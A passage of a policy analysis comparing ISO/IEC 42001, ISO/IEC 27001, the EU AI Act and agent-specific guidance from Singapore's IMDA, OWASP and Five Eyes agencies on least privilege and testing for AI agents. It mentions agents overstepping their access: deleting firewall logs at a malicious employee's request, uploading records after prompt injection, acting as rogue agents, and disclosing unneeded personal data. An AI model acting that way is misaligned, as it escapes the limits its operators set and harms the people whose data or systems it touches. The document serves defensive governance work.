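The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 follow the pattern of ISO's other management standards, covering the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. NIST has mapped a late draft of the standard to its own framework. In that mapping, clause 6.1.2 covers assessing AI risks and clause 6.1.3 covers choosing how to respond. Clause 8 requires the organisation to do both, and to assess how its AI affects people.

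Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. A company chooses the controls that suit its risks and explains its choices in a *Statement of Applicability*. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* warns that auditors examine this document closely and will object if a company omits a control without a credible reason.

IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* describes the controls on a system's life cycle. These require ways to verify the system, a deployment plan, processes for operation and monitoring, technical documentation and event logs. Other controls cover impact assessment, intended use and suppliers.

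### A certified company with an over-privileged agent

Suppose a certified company gives the report assistant all 11 permissions from the earlier example, although it needs only two. The assistant can then read, change and delete everything in three folders.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company has to do | Would this catch the nine unneeded permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and treatment | Identify risks, choose a response and have management accept what remains | It requires a documented decision, which may be to accept the risk |
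| Impact assessment | Assess effects on individuals, groups and society | Probably for payroll data, less so for old sales figures |
| Verification | Define tests and the criteria for passing them | Only if the company chose to test forbidden calls |
| Monitoring and event logs | Watch the system in use and keep records | Only after the assistant uses one of them |
| Intended use | Use the system as its documentation describes | Only if the documentation lists the permissions |
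| Suppliers | Check that suppliers' products fit the company's approach to AI | Only if that approach limits access |

None of these controls directly forbids excess authority. SureCloud lists impact assessments, data histories, oversight logs and *model cards* (short descriptions of a model) as the typical evidence for a 42001 audit. Auditors work from samples, and this evidence gives them little reason to open the credential settings, though an auditor who reads that the assistant uses "approved records" might ask to see its credentials and discover its access to the other two folders.

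An honest company could pass even if the auditor looked. Its risk assessment might record that the assistant can delete all three folders, that backups exist and that a manager has accepted the risk. The auditor could question whether accepting the risk fits the company's own risk criteria, but the standard doesn't set those criteria.

The company can make the audit much more useful by writing least privilege into its own AI policy. The nine extra permissions would then violate that policy, and the auditor could record a nonconformity.

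### The reply from ISO/IEC 27001

Defenders of 42001 can fairly object that this test uses the wrong standard. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, has 93 controls. Several cover access, including how a company grants, reviews and removes access rights, and how it restricts privileged access such as an administrator's. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes 42001 as leaving technical security controls to 27001. The two standards share a structure, so a company can run them as one management system, and 42001 has an annex on using it alongside other standards.

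This reply answers most of the case above. SureCloud lists access records as typical evidence for ISO/IEC 27001. An auditor who picked the assistant's account from those records would ask who approved its delete permissions and why, and when someone last reviewed them. The company would struggle to justify those permissions for an assistant that writes reports.

The two standards still leave several gaps for agents. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't specify how often a company must review access. If the company reviews access every 90 days and gives the assistant payroll access for a one-hour job just after a review, the assistant could keep that access for almost three months unless the company's own policy requires earlier removal. As with NIST's AC-6, an auditor could also accept access that fits the assistant's whole job but exceeds what today's report needs.

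Neither standard specifies how many test runs an agent needs or what failure rate is acceptable. Access controls can't govern what the assistant does with records it is allowed to read, such as combining them to infer sensitive information.

A company chooses which parts of its business each certificate covers. If its 42001 certificate covers the team that builds AI products and its 27001 certificate covers the data centre, an assistant that the finance department bought may fall under neither. A customer who relies on the certificates should read their scope first.

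### Work under way, and EU law

In June 2026, ISO listed no standard with a title specifically about agents in the programme of its joint AI committee with IEC. Standards on AI logging and human oversight were close to final approval. Work had only just begun on red teaming (testing by simulated attackers), the data to include in AI incident reports, and ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing 42001. Titles are weak evidence of content, and the logging standard could cover tool calls well.

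Standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. At that pace, a standard on agents proposed in December 2026 would be published between June 2028 and December 2029.

ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the new edition, *Information technology*. European adoption alone doesn't give it the presumption of conformity with the AI Act that a harmonised standard such as EN 18286 carries. A provider can use a 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, but must still show that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. This makes sense because the Act regulates particular systems, while 42001 certification assesses organisations.

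### Three documents written for agents

More specific advice has come from Singapore's government, the security organisation OWASP, and cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States).

In January 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. IMDA has since replaced it with version 1.5, which draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

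*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's list of ten risks, which has no legal force. OWASP (2025) calls the list a "globally peer-reviewed framework" and credits more than 100 experts.

The Five Eyes guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies wrote together. CISA (2026), one of the two American co-authors, announced it on 1 May. The guidance's recommendations to governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry are not binding.

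### What they recommend on permissions

All three recommend least privilege, but they explain it in different levels of detail. The Five Eyes agencies come closest to a rule for each task. They advise organisations to limit access to the exact resources, operations and period that a task needs, and to use credentials that expire when the task ends. An agent that needs extra access for part of a task should lose it as soon as that part is finished. Software should check every request instead of relying on a decision made at start-up, and agents should never change their own privileges.

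In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Limiting its write access to the files the patch needed to change would have prevented this.

The Five Eyes advice would rule out the report assistant's leftover payroll access, which ISO 27001 might allow for three months. But it doesn't explain how to work out the "exact" resources before the agent has a plan.

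IMDA gives more help with choosing controls. It prefers blocking a tool through access controls to telling the agent in its prompt not to use it, which fits the evidence on stated limits. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. It also recommends that an agent's authority expire after a set time or when a session ends, and that users be unable to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

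IMDA also recommends that authority generally be non-transferable. This is hard to apply to the report assistant, which has to share a draft with the reviewing agent. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when agents create sub-agents or act for several people with different permissions.

Two of IMDA's case studies show how much "minimum access" leaves open to interpretation. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential. The agent handles reference numbers and never sees salaries or bank details. This is the company's own account and includes no test results, but it is a clear example of access granted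 for a single task.

Stability Solutions, which records and verifies data, takes nearly the opposite approach. It gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. It added tighter controls for an agent that talks to outsiders. IMDA doesn't explain how this fits its advice on least privilege. Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task requires, so a company that defines the task as coordinating the whole business can justify almost any access.

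OWASP's list is more useful for finding problems than for setting permissions. Its ten risks are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

If an injected instruction makes the report assistant upload its records, the incident begins as goal hijack and becomes tool misuse. If the assistant uploads them on its own after an error, the incident could count as tool misuse or as a rogue agent. In both cases, someone still has to decide which permission to remove. TechRepublic reports that OWASP suggests measures including least privilege, strict input checks and human oversight. AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)* criticizes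 OWASP for introducing its principle of "least agency" without guidance on how to apply it.

### What they recommend on testing

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent finishes the job, follows procedures, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right permissions. It advises testers to examine the whole sequence of steps, run the agents both separately and together, and repeat tests with small variations. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends the direct test from the permission inventory described earlier, which is to attempt forbidden actions and confirm that the restrictions work.

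Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company, leaked data to users who weren't authorised to see it. The test covered all 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four business areas. Testers logged in with limited access and gradually asked indirect questions about other areas. A user who could see only property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those an authorised user received. An employer could use the same method to check whether the report assistant reveals payroll data to people who can't open the payroll folder.

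Another of IMDA's examples shows why testers should look beyond task success. Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need, so it could complete a form and still disclose too much. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received.

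The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent with different tools, levels of autonomy and surrounding agents. They warn that results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use, and that the resulting gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Yet they advise organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when an agent should get more access. Testing the permissions directly avoids part of this difficulty.

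Their advice on approvals is weaker. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but different models often make the same mistakes, so they may all approve a bad payment. For high-stakes actions, the agencies add a human approver. IMDA sensibly recommends checking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading the requests closely.

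None of this guidance gives employers a general pass mark. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate. MDDI, the ministry responsible for IMDA, said in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that separate guidelines on testing agents were in preparation. OWASP's list can help testers choose attacks, but AI Era criticises it for describing risks without testable requirements or audit procedures. Sotiropoulos and colleagues promised an "Agentic Adoption Challenge" with recognition and certification, but their announcement set no criteria for either.

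### New rules, or instructions for the old ones?

The case for keeping existing rules is that agents are software, which security rules already cover. The Five Eyes agencies write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should handle them within established cyber security frameworks. IMDA likewise describes the underlying risks as familiar. The European Commission considers the AI Act's definitions sufficient, and NIST's unfinished overlays would adapt existing controls.

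Incidents give this view some support. AISI's agents needed an open internet connection to reach strangers' projects, and restricting network access is an old precaution. ASD treats the Australian gym case as an example of an agent pursuing a goal in an unintended way, but the booking system also let one customer's software change another customer's place on the waiting list. A conventional access check would probably have prevented that change.

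New rules would also need to define an agent, and IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on a definition. If the law imposed extra duties for agents, some companies would call their agents workflows to avoid them.

Supporters of new rules can reply that the old ones were designed for a different kind of user. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for autonomous agents, a point Cybersecurity Dive highlighted in its coverage. IMDA points out that current authorisation systems usually have fixed scopes, while an agent's needs can change during a task. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, from the security vendor Aikido, adds that agents take instructions in ordinary language, combine tools while running and carry memory between sessions.

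These are good reasons for more specific instructions, but most of them don't require a new principle. Least privilege already rules out an unused permission to delete payroll records. It also covers access that should last ten minutes, but there is no agreed method for granting and withdrawing that access, so a new law that only required "least privilege for agents" would leave an auditor with the same questions.

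The argument for new rules is stronger where the existing rule is based on the wrong criterion. Under the EU AI Act, a coding agent's permissions don't affect its classification. Legislators would have to change the law to make them count, because guidance can't, though other European laws already cover much of the risk. No rule would solve the department closure example until somebody finds a way to enforce it.

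Voluntary guidance can be updated faster than formal standards. IMDA published a substantially revised framework four months after its first version, while ITU says a typical standard takes 18 to 36 months. But companies can ignore voluntary guidance. Customers can give it some force without waiting for legislators, for example by writing the Five Eyes advice on expiring credentials into supplier contracts and asking to see the results of direct permission tests.
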